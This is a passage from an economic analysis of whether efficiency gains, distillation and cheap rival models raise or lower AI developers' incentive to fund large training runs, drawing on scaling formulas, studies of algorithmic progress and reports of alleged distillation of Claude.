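| *v* ln *x* | *v* | unchanged | 4 times as much |
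| *v*√*x* | *v*²*g*/4 | 4 times as much | 16 times as much |
| *v*(1 − 1/*x*) | √(*v*/*g*) | half as much | twice as much |

In the logarithmic case, every doubling of effective compute adds the same amount of value, so the developer's best budget doesn't depend on its efficiency. This matches Amodei's weaker wording. In the square-root case, every quadrupling of effective compute doubles the model's value, and the developer's best budget rises in proportion to its efficiency. In the last row, value can never exceed *v*. A developer already close to that ceiling has little to gain from more effective compute, so it uses part of the efficiency gain to cut its budget.

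In general, whether spending rises depends on *R* = −*xV*″(*x*)/*V*′(*x*), the percentage by which the value of another unit of effective compute falls when effective compute grows by 1%. When *g* rises by 1%, the best *x* rises by 1/*R* per cent. Since *C* = *x*/*g*, spending changes by about (1/*R* − 1) per cent, so it rises only if *R* is below 1. *R* is 1 for the logarithm, ½ for the square root and 2 for the version with a ceiling.

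Whether efficiency gains favour a bigger or smaller budget depends on how well extra capability keeps its value. They favour a bigger budget if the next unit of effective compute is still worth more than half what it was before the developer doubled its effective compute, and a smaller one if it is worth less than half.

Effective compute rises in all three rows, as it does for any *V* with diminishing returns. The largest model therefore gets stronger even when its budget halves. A budget that falls because of better methods offers limited comfort to anyone worried about the largest model's abilities.

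Amodei's own numbers fall on the boundary. In the essay's illustration, a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. Each tenfold increase adds 20 percentage points, so if a model's value were proportional to the share of tasks it solves, *V* would be logarithmic and efficiency gains would not change the budget. The budget rises only if the harder tasks are worth more. If each tenfold increase in effective compute doubled the model's value, for example, a quadrupling of efficiency would raise the best budget by about 80%. Amodei evidently had something like this in mind, since the essay adds that another factor of ten may be the difference between an undergraduate and someone with a PhD.

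The calculation leaves out funding limits, competition and the option to wait. A developer that already spends all the money it can raise will spend the same amount after the gain, whatever the shape of *V*, unless investors provide more because its prospects have improved. *V* will probably change when rivals adopt the same method, because they may then offer a similar model at a lower price. A developer that expects another large gain next year also has some reason to wait for it.

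### The case for saturation

The history of ordinary computers shows that *R* can change over time. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less*, also a response to DeepSeek, reports that the real cost of computation fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006. As computation became cheaper, spending on computing equipment grew from a negligible share of the US economy in 1959 to about 1% by 2000. The share fell after the dot-com crash, although computers continued to improve. One possible reason is that most people who wanted a computer already had one and would have gained little from a second.

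Epoch AI expects it to be a long time before better methods reduce total spending on AI, because AI might do the work of people. Wages make up about 60% of the US economy and computing hardware about 0.6%, so spending has a lot of room to grow if AI can replace much human labour. Epoch AI accepts that better methods would eventually reduce total spending if AI progress stopped at roughly the level of chatbots. It also notes that spending on AI computing rose more than a thousandfold during years of rapid efficiency gains. This shows that budgets can rise while efficiency improves, but not that efficiency made them rise, since they might have grown as fast or faster without it.

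The machine-learning researcher Colin Raffel suspects that saturation is near for many uses. His *When will language models be good enough?* (2026) borrows a comparison from a talk by Maciej Cegłowski. By the mid-1960s, aircraft had been getting faster for decades, and Boeing treated the 747 as secondary to its planned supersonic airliner. Sixty years later, airliners still look much like the 747. Supersonic aircraft were expensive to build and fly, and halving the time of an Atlantic crossing wasn't worth the money or the noise.

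Raffel thinks language models may go the same way, because the cost of training the leading ones has been growing about fivefold a year while many users already have what they need. Finding a taco recipe, for example, doesn't require a model that can solve open problems in mathematics. Raffel also cites Simon Willison's account of asking Claude Fable 5 to fix a small visual bug in a program. The model built an elaborate system for taking screenshots before it changed two lines of code. Raffel argues that a weaker model with suitable tools would probably have done as well, and that researchers might do better to shrink models that are already good enough than to build larger ones.

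This argument is persuasive for tasks with a natural end point. A recipe can only be so good, and a passenger who has landed in New York doesn't need more speed. But a developer's return on a large training run depends on its most demanding customers, and the heaviest spenders in Ramp's data bought more when new frontier models appeared in July 2026. Supersonic flight also stayed expensive, whereas the price of a given level of AI ability falls severalfold each year, so a use that isn't worth the price now may be worth it soon.

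### The model behind "Meek Models"

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* gives saturation a mathematical form. It concerns loss, the standard measure of a language model's prediction errors. A model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and its loss is lower when it gave more probability to the token that actually came next. Thompson takes the relation between loss and training computation *C*, now in operations and not in dollars, from earlier experiments:

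*L*(*C*) = 1070 × *C*^(−0.155) + 1.7

The 1.7 is the part of the loss that no amount of computation removes, because human text is partly unpredictable. Ten times as much computation reduces the rest by only about 30%, and halving it requires nearly 90 times as much.

The "meek" developer keeps its budget at $1,000 a year, while the leader multiplies its budget by about 3.57 annually. Each year, better chips give both of them 1.4 times as much computation per dollar, and better algorithms make that computation 2.8 times as effective. The meek developer's effective compute therefore grows 3.9-fold a year, and the leader's grows 14-fold.

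With these numbers, the gap in loss between the leader and someone spending $1,000 starts at zero and peaks at roughly 0.20 after about 3.3 years, when the leader is spending around $70,000. After ten years the leader spends about $340 million and the gap has fallen to 0.09. After fifteen years the leader would have to spend nearly $200 billion to be 0.03 ahead. Thompson reckons that $1,000 paid for a leading model in about 2017, so the gap for that budget should already have peaked.

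The timing depends heavily on the exponent. With an older estimate of 0.057 instead of 0.155, the gap would keep widening for about ten years. But the gap eventually shrinks under any law of this form if both developers continue to benefit from the same improvements.

Thompson also considers people who only want to run a model. On a cautious reading of price trends, a user with a fixed budget per token can afford an effectively larger model each year, by a factor of about nine. The gap closes much faster in this case, and it disappears once the user can afford to run the leading model. Test scores up to 2025 are consistent with this. The best models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had come much closer to the best models overall on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. The evidence for training budgets is much weaker. The study found a constant or growing gap using parameter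 counts as a rough substitute for training computation, but reported the data as inconclusive.

This model assumes that the leader raises its budget every year regardless of the return, so it predicts what the spending achieves but not whether the spending will continue. Combining the model's loss formula with the budget calculation above gives a rough answer. If an AI model's value to the developer is proportional to the amount of loss it removes, *R* is 1.155, and a quadrupling of efficiency reduces the best budget by about 17%. If the value instead doubles every time the removable part of the loss halves, *R* is 0.845, and the same gain in efficiency raises the best budget by about 29%. Both cases have the same diminishing returns to computation, so the results differ only because of how lower loss turns into money, which the loss formula doesn't specify.

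### What a small gap in loss can hide

A lead of a few hundredths in loss adds up because it applies to every token. The paper includes a formula for how many tokens an ideal observer would need to tell which of two models predicts human text better, if the observer sees the probabilities both models assign and accepts a 5% risk of error. The observer would need about 13 tokens with the gap of 0.20, and about 30 with the year-ten gap of 0.09. A paragraph would therefore be enough for this observer to detect the difference even after the meek developer had been catching up for ten years. An ordinary reader might need far more text and might not care about the difference.

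Useful work also tends to require many correct steps. When Thompson models a task as several test questions that must all be answered correctly, the leader's advantage lasts longer as the number of questions grows. According to the study, a tiny difference in overall loss can also hide a large difference in one skill. For instance, few tokens on the internet involve arithmetic, but a model can predict them reliably only if it has learned the rules.

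In November 2026 OpenAI released loss figures for its own models that support the same point. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers use such figures to compare models, arguing that most other techniques only harness the intelligence that comes from learning to predict data. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on the company's test data, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI measured these losses on its own program code, so they aren't on the same scale as the figures in "Meek Models". Still, a difference of about 0.08 separated two generations of its products, and a further 0.15 separated GPT-4 from the model that produced original mathematics.

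The leader's progress has not slowed as the formula suggests, either. With steady growth in effective compute, each year's fall in the leader's loss should be about a third smaller than the last. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits a trend to OpenAI's figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026, at about 0.156 a year. The faster trend covers less than a year and could be due to larger runs, better methods or both. Low-cost developers may eventually copy some of the improvement. But for now it is hard to argue that OpenAI has little left to gain from improving its largest models.

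Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, examined open-weight models that reason at length before answering. Among models with the same pre-training loss, scores on a broad index of ability rose about half as fast (plausibly 35% to 75% as fast) as they did at the open-weight frontier. Much of the improvement evidently comes after pre-training, so a gap in ability could remain after the gap in loss has closed. But a developer with a modest budget can also use post-training to catch up, so this finding makes loss a weaker guide to ability without clearly favouring either side.

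### Whether efficiency gains favour large budgets

So far we have assumed that a new method multiplies everyone's effective compute by the same factor *g*. If some methods help large runs more than small ones, developers have another reason to spend. Suppose a new method makes effective compute proportional to *C*^1.2 instead of *C*. In the logarithmic case, where multiplying effective compute by *g* leaves the budget unchanged, this method raises the best budget by 20%.

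Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for such methods among the advances of 2012 to 2023. They trained small networks with modern components removed one at a time, and measured how much more computation each network needed to reach the same loss. Most components cut computation by less than a factor of two. The separate savings multiply to a factor of 21.7, but the improvements overlapped, and the whole set cut computation by only a factor of 7.9 compared with an older type of network.

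They then compared networks of different sizes. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, replaced an older design called the LSTM, and its advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation to reach a modest target for loss, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The researchers identified one other advance whose benefit grows with scale, the switch from the Kaplan rule to the Chinchilla rule for dividing a growing budget between parameters and training text. The Kaplan rule enlarged the network too much and the text too little, which wasted more computation as training runs got bigger. The Chinchilla rule increases both in equal proportion.

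These two advances account for 91% of the efficiency gains in MIT FutureTech's summary of the work, which projects the results to the amount of computation used in leading 2025 models. The revised paper gives 88%, at the 2023 level of computation. The share is calculated on logarithms, because the gains multiply. The two advances improve efficiency by a factor of about 1,300 and everything else by about 2.6, for a total of 3,360. For very small training runs, better algorithms may have improved efficiency by a factor of only about 20 over the period, which is less than the gain from better chips. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress in algorithms has benefited developers with large budgets more than those with small budgets.

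That conclusion depends on a very long extrapolation. The largest network in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI notes that the projections extend about five orders of magnitude beyond the computation the researchers used. The experiments also left out improvements in training data, which may explain more of the overall gain than algorithms do. Every developer already uses Transformers, so the steeper payoff to scale they brought helps explain why budgets grew in the past but doesn't show that the next discovery will have the same effect. In the paper, the measured gain also depends on which older model is used for comparison. One later improvement, which activates only part of a network for each token, appears to bring gains of 63% a year compared with an LSTM but none compared with an ordinary Transformer, because its advantage over the Transformer stays at a constant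 factor of two.

A University of Chicago team that reviewed the history of algorithmic advances reports that the largest ones took a lot of computation to develop and validate (*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest post for Epoch AI). This gives some support to the idea that big advances need big budgets. If they do, a company that cuts its large experiments to save money may also miss the next big efficiency gain.

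In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) collected MMLU-Pro scores and training computation for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They then used a statistical model to estimate how much of the differences in score came from computation, progress shared by the whole field, lasting advantages of particular developers (the "secret sauce") and factors specific to each model.

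At the frontier, computation explained 80–90% of performance. Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model at the start of the period, scored 30% after a correction for guessing. GPT-4.5, the best at the end, scored 85% and used about 5,000 times as much training computation. The estimated contribution of computation alone was larger than the whole improvement, because GPT-4.5 made relatively poor use of its computation by OpenAI's standards.

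Technique mattered far more below the frontier. Among major developers, the least computation used to reach a modest score of 15% fell about 50-fold, with shared progress and company-specific methods contributing about equally. Some developers matched others' performance with as little as one-sixtieth of the computation. Mertens and colleagues conclude that secret methods do more to fit existing abilities into smaller, cheaper models than to extend the frontier.

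This does not necessarily contradict the finding that small runs gained little from new algorithms, because the two studies measure different things. Company-specific methods in the later study include better data and the use of larger models as teachers, and the small-network experiments left out both. Small models may have improved so much partly because large ones helped train them.

The study suggests that developers have not been able to lead through better methods alone and have also had to budget for computation. But computation accounts for a large share of the progress partly because its quantity grew so much. If the training computation of the top models had risen tenfold instead of 5,000-fold, the same statistical model would have attributed much more of the progress to better methods. Many of the figures for closed models are outside estimates, although the main result holds without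 them. The data also exclude models that reason at length before answering, and they end five months before the release of GPT-5, which probably improved on GPT-4.5 with less computation.

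## How small models depend on large ones

Developers often use large models to help train small ones, which makes the two complements in production even though they compete for buyers. If a company stopped building large models, its small ones might soon stop improving. How much this supports investment in large models depends on whether each new small model needs a new large one or can be trained with an old one or another company's.

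### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model. The student may learn from the teacher's probabilities, its generated text, or both.

Take a training text that contains the words "the soup was too hot". In ordinary pre-training, the student learns only that "hot" came next. A teacher might give "hot" a probability of 45%, "salty" 25% and "cold" 10%, so a single example teaches the student about several plausible continuations. Google trained small models this way for its open-weight Gemma 2 family, and its report *Gemma 2* (2024) adds that Gemini 1.5 used distillation too. At each token, the student minimises

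−Σₓ *P*ₜ(*x*) log *P*ₛ(*x*)

where *P*ₜ(*x*) and *P*ₛ(*x*) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token *x*. The sum is smallest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

A developer who can't see the teacher's probabilities can still use text the teacher writes, known as synthetic data. The developer asks the teacher for explanations, exercises or worked answers, throws out the bad ones and trains the student on the rest. The most valuable kind is probably the reasoning trace, the intermediate steps a reasoning model writes before its answer.

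A student model that only copies good answers gets no practice dealing with its own mistakes. Alibaba's method for its small Qwen3 models partly addresses this, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). The student first trains on the teacher's answers. It then writes its own answers, and the developer adjusts it so that the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens move closer to the teacher's. Alibaba made six models this way, ranging from 0.6 billion to 30 billion parameters, using two larger Qwen3 models as teachers. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same procedure for small models that also handle images.

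The choice of student matters a lot. When DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, it also released students it made from Alibaba's older Qwen2.5 models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares their scores on AIME and MATH, two sets of competition mathematics problems, and on the GPQA science questions.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
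| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept most of R1's score on MATH but little more than a third of its score on the harder AIME problems. Judging by MATH alone would therefore exaggerate how well distilled models can replace large ones. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad set of abilities.

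A stronger teacher can produce a worse student. In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, most of them at Apple, trained teachers and students with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters. Improving the teacher improved the student up to a point and then made it worse, because the student could no longer imitate the teacher. A very small model may therefore gain little from learning directly from the newest frontier model, although a developer can sometimes get around this by distilling through a medium-sized one.

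### Distilling one's own model or a rival's

A laboratory that distils its own model can see all the model's output probabilities and its complete reasoning traces. It can use a teacher it has never released, and it pays only for the computation. It can also train the teacher and student side by side, as Meta did for some of its Llama 4 models, so that the student is trained on as much data as the teacher. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes distillation as a routine way for frontier developers to make cheaper versions of their own models for customers.

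A rival usually sees only a model's finished text, perhaps with a summary of the reasoning. It can use only models that are on sale, and the seller can cut off its access. But the text is cheap. DeepSeek trained its student models on about 800,000 examples, which Epoch AI estimates at around 4 billion tokens. At $25 per million output tokens, the list price of Claude Opus 4.8, that much text would cost about $100,000.

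### Whether models must grow before they can shrink

In 2024 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, argued that models "have to first get larger before they can get smaller". He thought models were so large because wasteful training made them memorise much of the internet, where examples of good thinking are mixed with trivia. Large models could help rewrite this material into better training data. Each model would help prepare the data for the next, until the data were so good that even a model the size of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, would seem clever. Such a model might do slightly worse on tests of knowledge because it wouldn't remember all its chemistry.

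Gundlach and colleagues estimated in a separate paper that the computation needed for answers of a given quality falls about threefold a year, after allowing for cheaper hardware and price competition. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026) proposes that distillation is the main reason. As the best models improve, the small models distilled from them also improve and reach standards that used to require a bigger model. If Byrnes is right, the computation needed would eventually fall more slowly once large models stopped improving.

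Byrnes admits having no experience training language models and doesn't measure how much of the saving in inference costs comes from distillation. Other changes make inference cheaper too, such as activating only part of a network for each token and writing software that uses chips more efficiently. Google's and Alibaba's accounts of their small models show that distillation is common, which makes Byrnes's explanation plausible, but they don't show that distillation accounts for most of the saving.

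The weaknesses of small models fit Karpathy's account fairly well. Judging by their speed, OpenAI's "mini" models plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. Epoch AI reports that people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, but the minis often do worse on tasks that depend on recalling facts.

Karpathy's later project, nanochat, also supports part of the claim. For about $73, it trains a model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost roughly $43,000 to train, about 600 times as much. Byrnes suggests the difference could break down into a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from software optimisation and 8 from better data. The data is FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Its makers had a large model, Llama 3 70B, grade a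 sample of pages, then trained a small filter on the grades. A large model therefore contributed to what may be the biggest of these savings, but that model already existed and anyone could download it.

Small models can also help improve large ones. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports an experiment with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and gets rewards for good answers. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model this way, then transferred the change in its behaviour to a 7-billion-parameter model. For the same number of training steps, the larger model performed better than when it practised on the problems itself. Training the small model took about 160 hours on 32 chips, compared with about 320 hours for the larger one, and the transfer added only 4 hours on 8 chips. If the method works at much larger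 sizes, good small models would make it cheaper to improve large ones. However, both models in the experiment were R1 students from the table above, so they had already gained much of their ability from a larger teacher.

### Small models with and without a teacher

Some very small models depend heavily on text written by larger ones. In 2023 Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li of Microsoft Research had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write TinyStories, a large collection of stories using only words a three- or four-year-old would know. Models with under 10 million parameters trained on TinyStories could write fluent stories several paragraphs long, while GPT-2's smallest version, with more than ten times as many parameters, struggled to stay coherent for that long. But the TinyStories models can only write about the simple world of those stories. They are useful for research, but hardly anyone would pay for one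 in place of a frontier model.

Microsoft's phi models applied the idea to more useful work. The first, phi-1, had 1.3 billion parameters and trained on about 7 billion tokens of carefully selected code, plus textbooks and exercises written by GPT-3.5. It solved 50.6% of the problems in HumanEval, a standard test of short Python programs, but could do little besides write Python. By December 2024, the 14-billion-parameter phi-4 beat GPT-4o, the main teacher for its synthetic data, on GPQA and competition mathematics. But it scored 3% on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, compared with GPT-4o's 39%. A small model can thus overtake its teacher at reasoning while remaining far behind in factual recall, much as Karpathy had predicted.

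Good small models don't always need a teacher, though. Meta trained the first LLaMA models, which Sernau's memo described as a threat to Google, on publicly available text without a larger teacher model. The 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most tests with less than a tenth of its parameters, mainly because Meta trained it on far more text. Busbridge and colleagues found that ordinary training always matches distillation once the student gets enough text and computation. Their experiments measured only pre-training loss, so they don't show whether a small model could learn long reasoning as efficiently without a teacher's traces.

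The Tiny Recursive Model, which Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung published in October 2025, is a more extreme case. It has about 7 million parameters and was trained without a teacher model. It keeps a draft answer and working notes, updates the notes several times, revises the draft, and repeats. After training on 1,000 Sudoku puzzles and many reshuffled copies of them, it solved 87% of a very hard test set. It also scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1, which requires working out a rule from a few coloured grids, and 8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. Those scores were higher than the ones Jolicoeur-Martineau reported for Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, though large models have since done much better.

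This model can't hold a conversation or read an email, and each type of puzzle requires a new training run. It shows that a tiny network can do well without a large one's help when a task has a fixed format and clear right answers. Most of the work that people pay for language models to do requires broad knowledge of language and the world. Large teachers seem to save developers a lot of money on that work, even if developers could manage without them.

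### One costly run and several products

Whether distillation saves money depends on who else uses the teacher. Training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens takes roughly 6*ND* operations, and running it over the same text takes about 2*ND*. If *N*ₛ and *D*ₛ are the student's parameters and training tokens, and *N*ₜ and *D*ₜ are the teacher's, the full cost of producing one student is about

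6*N*ₛ*D*ₛ + 2*N*ₜ*D*ₛ + 6*N*ₜ*D*ₜ

For example, suppose a developer trains a teacher with 10 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens and uses it to teach a student with 1 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens. If training the student takes 6 units of computation, running the teacher takes 20 and training the teacher takes 120, the total is 146. If the teacher already exists, the total falls to 26. If five students of this size share a newly trained teacher and its stored outputs, the total averages 34 units per student.

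Busbridge and colleagues found that a developer who wants just one small model and has no teacher should spend the whole budget on training that model directly instead of distilling it. Distillation can be worthwhile if the teacher already exists, or if the developer will also sell the teacher or use it for several students. Companies that offer families of models, such as Anthropic (Fable, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku) and OpenAI (Sol, Terra and Luna), are in that position. Taboga points out that such families also protect their makers, because a rival that matches one model doesn't replace the whole range.

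Sales of cheap models can therefore help repay a large training run, but it would be a mistake to credit the run with all of those sales. Suppose the run costs $1 billion, the large model earns a margin of $600 million, and the small models distilled from it earn $700 million. The family earns $1.3 billion, so the run seems to pay for itself. But if small models distilled from the previous large model would have earned $400 million anyway, the new run adds only $900 million and loses money. In general, a new large run is worthwhile if

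*M*ₗ + (*M*ₙ − *M*ₒ) > *F*

where *M*ₗ is the margin on the large model, *M*ₙ and *M*ₒ are the margins on small models taught by the new and the old teacher, and *F* is here the cost of the run. The product family gives a developer a strong reason to train a new large model only if the new teacher makes the small models much more profitable. At Anthropic the cheapest tier may add little either way, given how little Ramp's customers spent on Haiku.

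Small models could also help fund large ones indirectly. When OpenAI released GPT-4o mini, a cheap version of its main model, in 2024, the researcher Leon Lang suggested that a cheap release brings in revenue, which encourages investment in the next generation. It also leads other companies to build the developer's model into their software, and some of these customers will probably stay for years. And it shows many people what AI can do for them, so more of them will want the next, more expensive model. The developer has enough computing capacity to serve all these people with a small model, but not with its largest one.

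Buyers on OpenRouter moved to better models during 2025, which fits Lang's argument. The slow uptake of Claude Fable 5 in 2026 suggests that demand for better models depends heavily on price. Lang also suggested that a market leader might delay releasing a new large model for a year or two because it could earn enough by spreading small ones.

Lang also doubted that the methods that improve small models would do much at the frontier. If small models get their ability from larger ones, the largest model has nothing larger to learn from. Developers can partly get around this by having a model think for a long time about a problem, which can produce better answers than it gives at once, and then training it on those answers. Byrnes counts this as another form of distillation.

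### The limits of copying

If rivals can benefit from a large model by copying it, they depend on it without helping to pay for it. In February 2026 Anthropic alleged that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on the results. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax allegedly switched nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. If so, MiniMax thought the newer model's outputs were worth collecting even though it already had plenty from the old one.

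The alleged copying then grew. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reported Anthropic's claim that operators linked to Alibaba had held 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, one of seven Chinese laboratories it accuses of copying. Anthropic saw no attempts to copy its Mythos models, which are not open to the public.

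These accusations come from Anthropic, which competes with the accused companies and campaigns for the export controls that it says such copying undermines. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, which was among the seven companies accused in September. Tian called distillation a widely used technique and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic also considers distillation in general legitimate, and Tian's defense doesn't answer the charge about fraudulent accounts.

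Zhang Yiming, the founder of TikTok's owner ByteDance, reportedly banned researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). So a well-funded company can apparently develop models without distilling its rivals' models, though more slowly.

Copying works less well for long tasks. Taboga explains this with a simple calculation. Suppose a student has a probability ε of departing from what its teacher would have done at each step, and the steps are independent. The probability of at least one departure in *T* steps is

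1 − (1 − ε)^*T*

If a student model has a 1% chance of departing from its teacher's behaviour at each step, the chance that it does so at least once in 100 steps is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. After a departure, the student is in a situation that the teacher's examples may not cover, so it's more likely to make further mistakes. A model trained by reinforcement learning has practised in the situations its own mistakes lead to, and has learned to recover from some of them.

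Recovery makes a large difference. If the student can correct 90% of its departures, the chance that at least one is left uncorrected after 100 steps is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 10%. Developers who want reliable agents therefore have a reason to pay for reinforcement learning even if they have copied a good teacher. They can also use the teacher for part of that training. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers, and such grades can serve as rewards for a student practising on its own.

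Sellers also hide their models' full reasoning, the output copiers most want. Anthropic now shows users a summary of Claude's reasoning instead, which makes copied transcripts less useful for training. Anthropic reports that several laboratories still extracted some of the full traces.

Epoch AI considered whether this lets poorer developers keep up. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computation as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. A follower can close such a gap only with methods that help it more than they help the leader. Inventing better algorithms probably won't give followers that advantage, because the richest companies can afford more experiments and hire the best researchers. Followers can copy published or leaked ideas, but leaders can copy followers' ideas too. A follower that learns a new method on the day of a release may also need months to train a model with it.

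Distillation favours the follower. Epoch AI estimated that it could save several-fold in computation across a broad range of abilities, though the evidence is thin. Olmo 3, an open model, outperformed the best open models of its size on several tests with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only part of its training. MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens from Claude, enough to improve a model's post-training meaningfully. Epoch AI tentatively concluded that distillation shrinks a tenfold gap in computation several-fold but probably doesn't close it. If distillation made a follower's computation three times as effective, for instance, the leader would still be ahead by a factor of more than three.

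Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the frontier in July 2026, three months after that analysis. It ranked third on a broad index of ability, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Taboga notes that Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied training K3 on data from Claude. Even if it did, copying did not replace scale, because K3 has more than four times as many parameters as DeepSeek-R1.

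## Whether cheap rivals weaken the case for the next large model

The third premise of the substitution argument is that a developer will earn less from its next large training run once cheap models take some of its customers. This is probably true, but the developer may still have more reason to train. Its incentive is the difference between its profit with the new model and its profit without it, and that difference can grow even if cheap rivals lower both profits.

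Suppose a developer already sells one large model and can train a better one for $10 billion. The table shows the developer's earnings over the period the new model would be on sale, in billions of dollars and before subtracting the cost of training.

| Situation | Earnings with the old model | Earnings with the new model | Cost of training | Gain from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cheap rivals | 8 | 20 | 10 | 2 |
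| Cheap rivals that catch up slowly | 1 | 14 | 10 | 3 |
| Cheap rivals that catch up quickly | 1 | 10 | 10 | −1 |

In the second row, cheap rivals take $6 billion from the new model and $7 billion from the old one. The developer is worse off than it would be without rivals, but its gain from training the new model rises from $2 billion to $3 billion. In the third row, the rivals catch up sooner, and training is no longer profitable.

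The two rows differ only in how long the lead lasts. Say the new model is on sale for 20 months and earns $1.1 billion a month while it is ahead of the cheap models, then $0.1 billion a month once they catch up. A 12-month lead brings in $14 billion and an 8-month lead $10 billion. In general, training pays if the lead is longer than

*L* = (*F* + *O* − *bT*) / (*a* − *b*)

where *F* is the cost of training, *O* is what the old model would have earned, *T* is the number of months on sale, and *a* and *b* are the new model's monthly earnings before and after rivals catch up. With these numbers, the developer breaks even at nine months.

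Cheap models can shorten or lengthen the lead a developer needs. They make the old model less valuable, which lowers *O* in the formula and shortens the required lead. If they also force down the price of the newest model, *a* falls and the required lead grows. Cheap models also leave the developer with less cash, because the models it already sells earn less. A worthwhile training run may then never happen if investors won't pay for it.

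### Competition and the incentive to innovate

In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow made the same comparison for inventions in general. A firm in a competitive industry earns little before it invents something, so nearly all the profit from the invention is a gain. A monopolist already earns a good profit from its old product and loses that profit when the new one replaces it. Economists call this the replacement effect, and in the example it is the $8 billion in the first row. AI developers also replace their own products. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025, most of its use on OpenRouter seems to have come from the previous model.

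Arrow's result requires that the inventor can stop others from copying the invention and that the monopolist is the only firm that could make it. AI developers meet neither condition. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery showed in 1982 that when the second condition fails, the monopolist may have a stronger incentive to make the invention than its rival does, because it stands to lose its whole position if the rival makes it first.

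For Anthropic, "profit without a new model" means profit while OpenAI and Google release theirs. That figure is probably low even without cheap models, so the $8 billion in the first row is too high for a developer with rivals at the frontier. If the old model would earn only $3 billion and the rest of the row stayed the same, the gain from training would be $7 billion. Cheap rivals would then cut that gain to $3 billion even if they caught up slowly. So cheap models are most likely to encourage training at a company whose position is otherwise safe, and no frontier developer was in that position in 2026.

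Philippe Aghion and four co-authors proposed a more general relation in 2005, in *Competition and Innovation: An Inverted-U Relationship*. In their theory, two firms compete in each industry, and neither can get more than one step ahead. Tougher competition reduces the profits of firms that are level, which gives each more reason to pull ahead. It also discourages a firm that is behind, because catching up would earn it little. When competition is mild, most industries are level and the first effect is stronger, so more competition increases innovation. When competition is already fierce, level firms soon separate, most industries have a leader and a laggard, and more competition reduces innovation. The economists found this pattern in the patents of British listed companies from 1973 to 1994. Aamir Hashmi later found a mildly negative relation in American data, so the curve may not hold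 everywhere.

AI developers are hard to place on that curve. In the theory, a leader gains nothing by taking a second step ahead, because the laggard then copies the first one automatically, but AI developers keep training new models when they are ahead. The study also measured competition by profit margins across an industry, and a cheap model that can do most but not all of what a large one does creates a different kind of pressure.

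An earlier paper by Aghion and other colleagues, *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (2001), is closer to distillation because its model includes copying. In that model, a little imitation almost always speeds up growth because firms draw level more often and then race to get ahead, but too much always slows growth because no firm keeps a lead long enough to profit from it. These results refine the second and third rows of the table.

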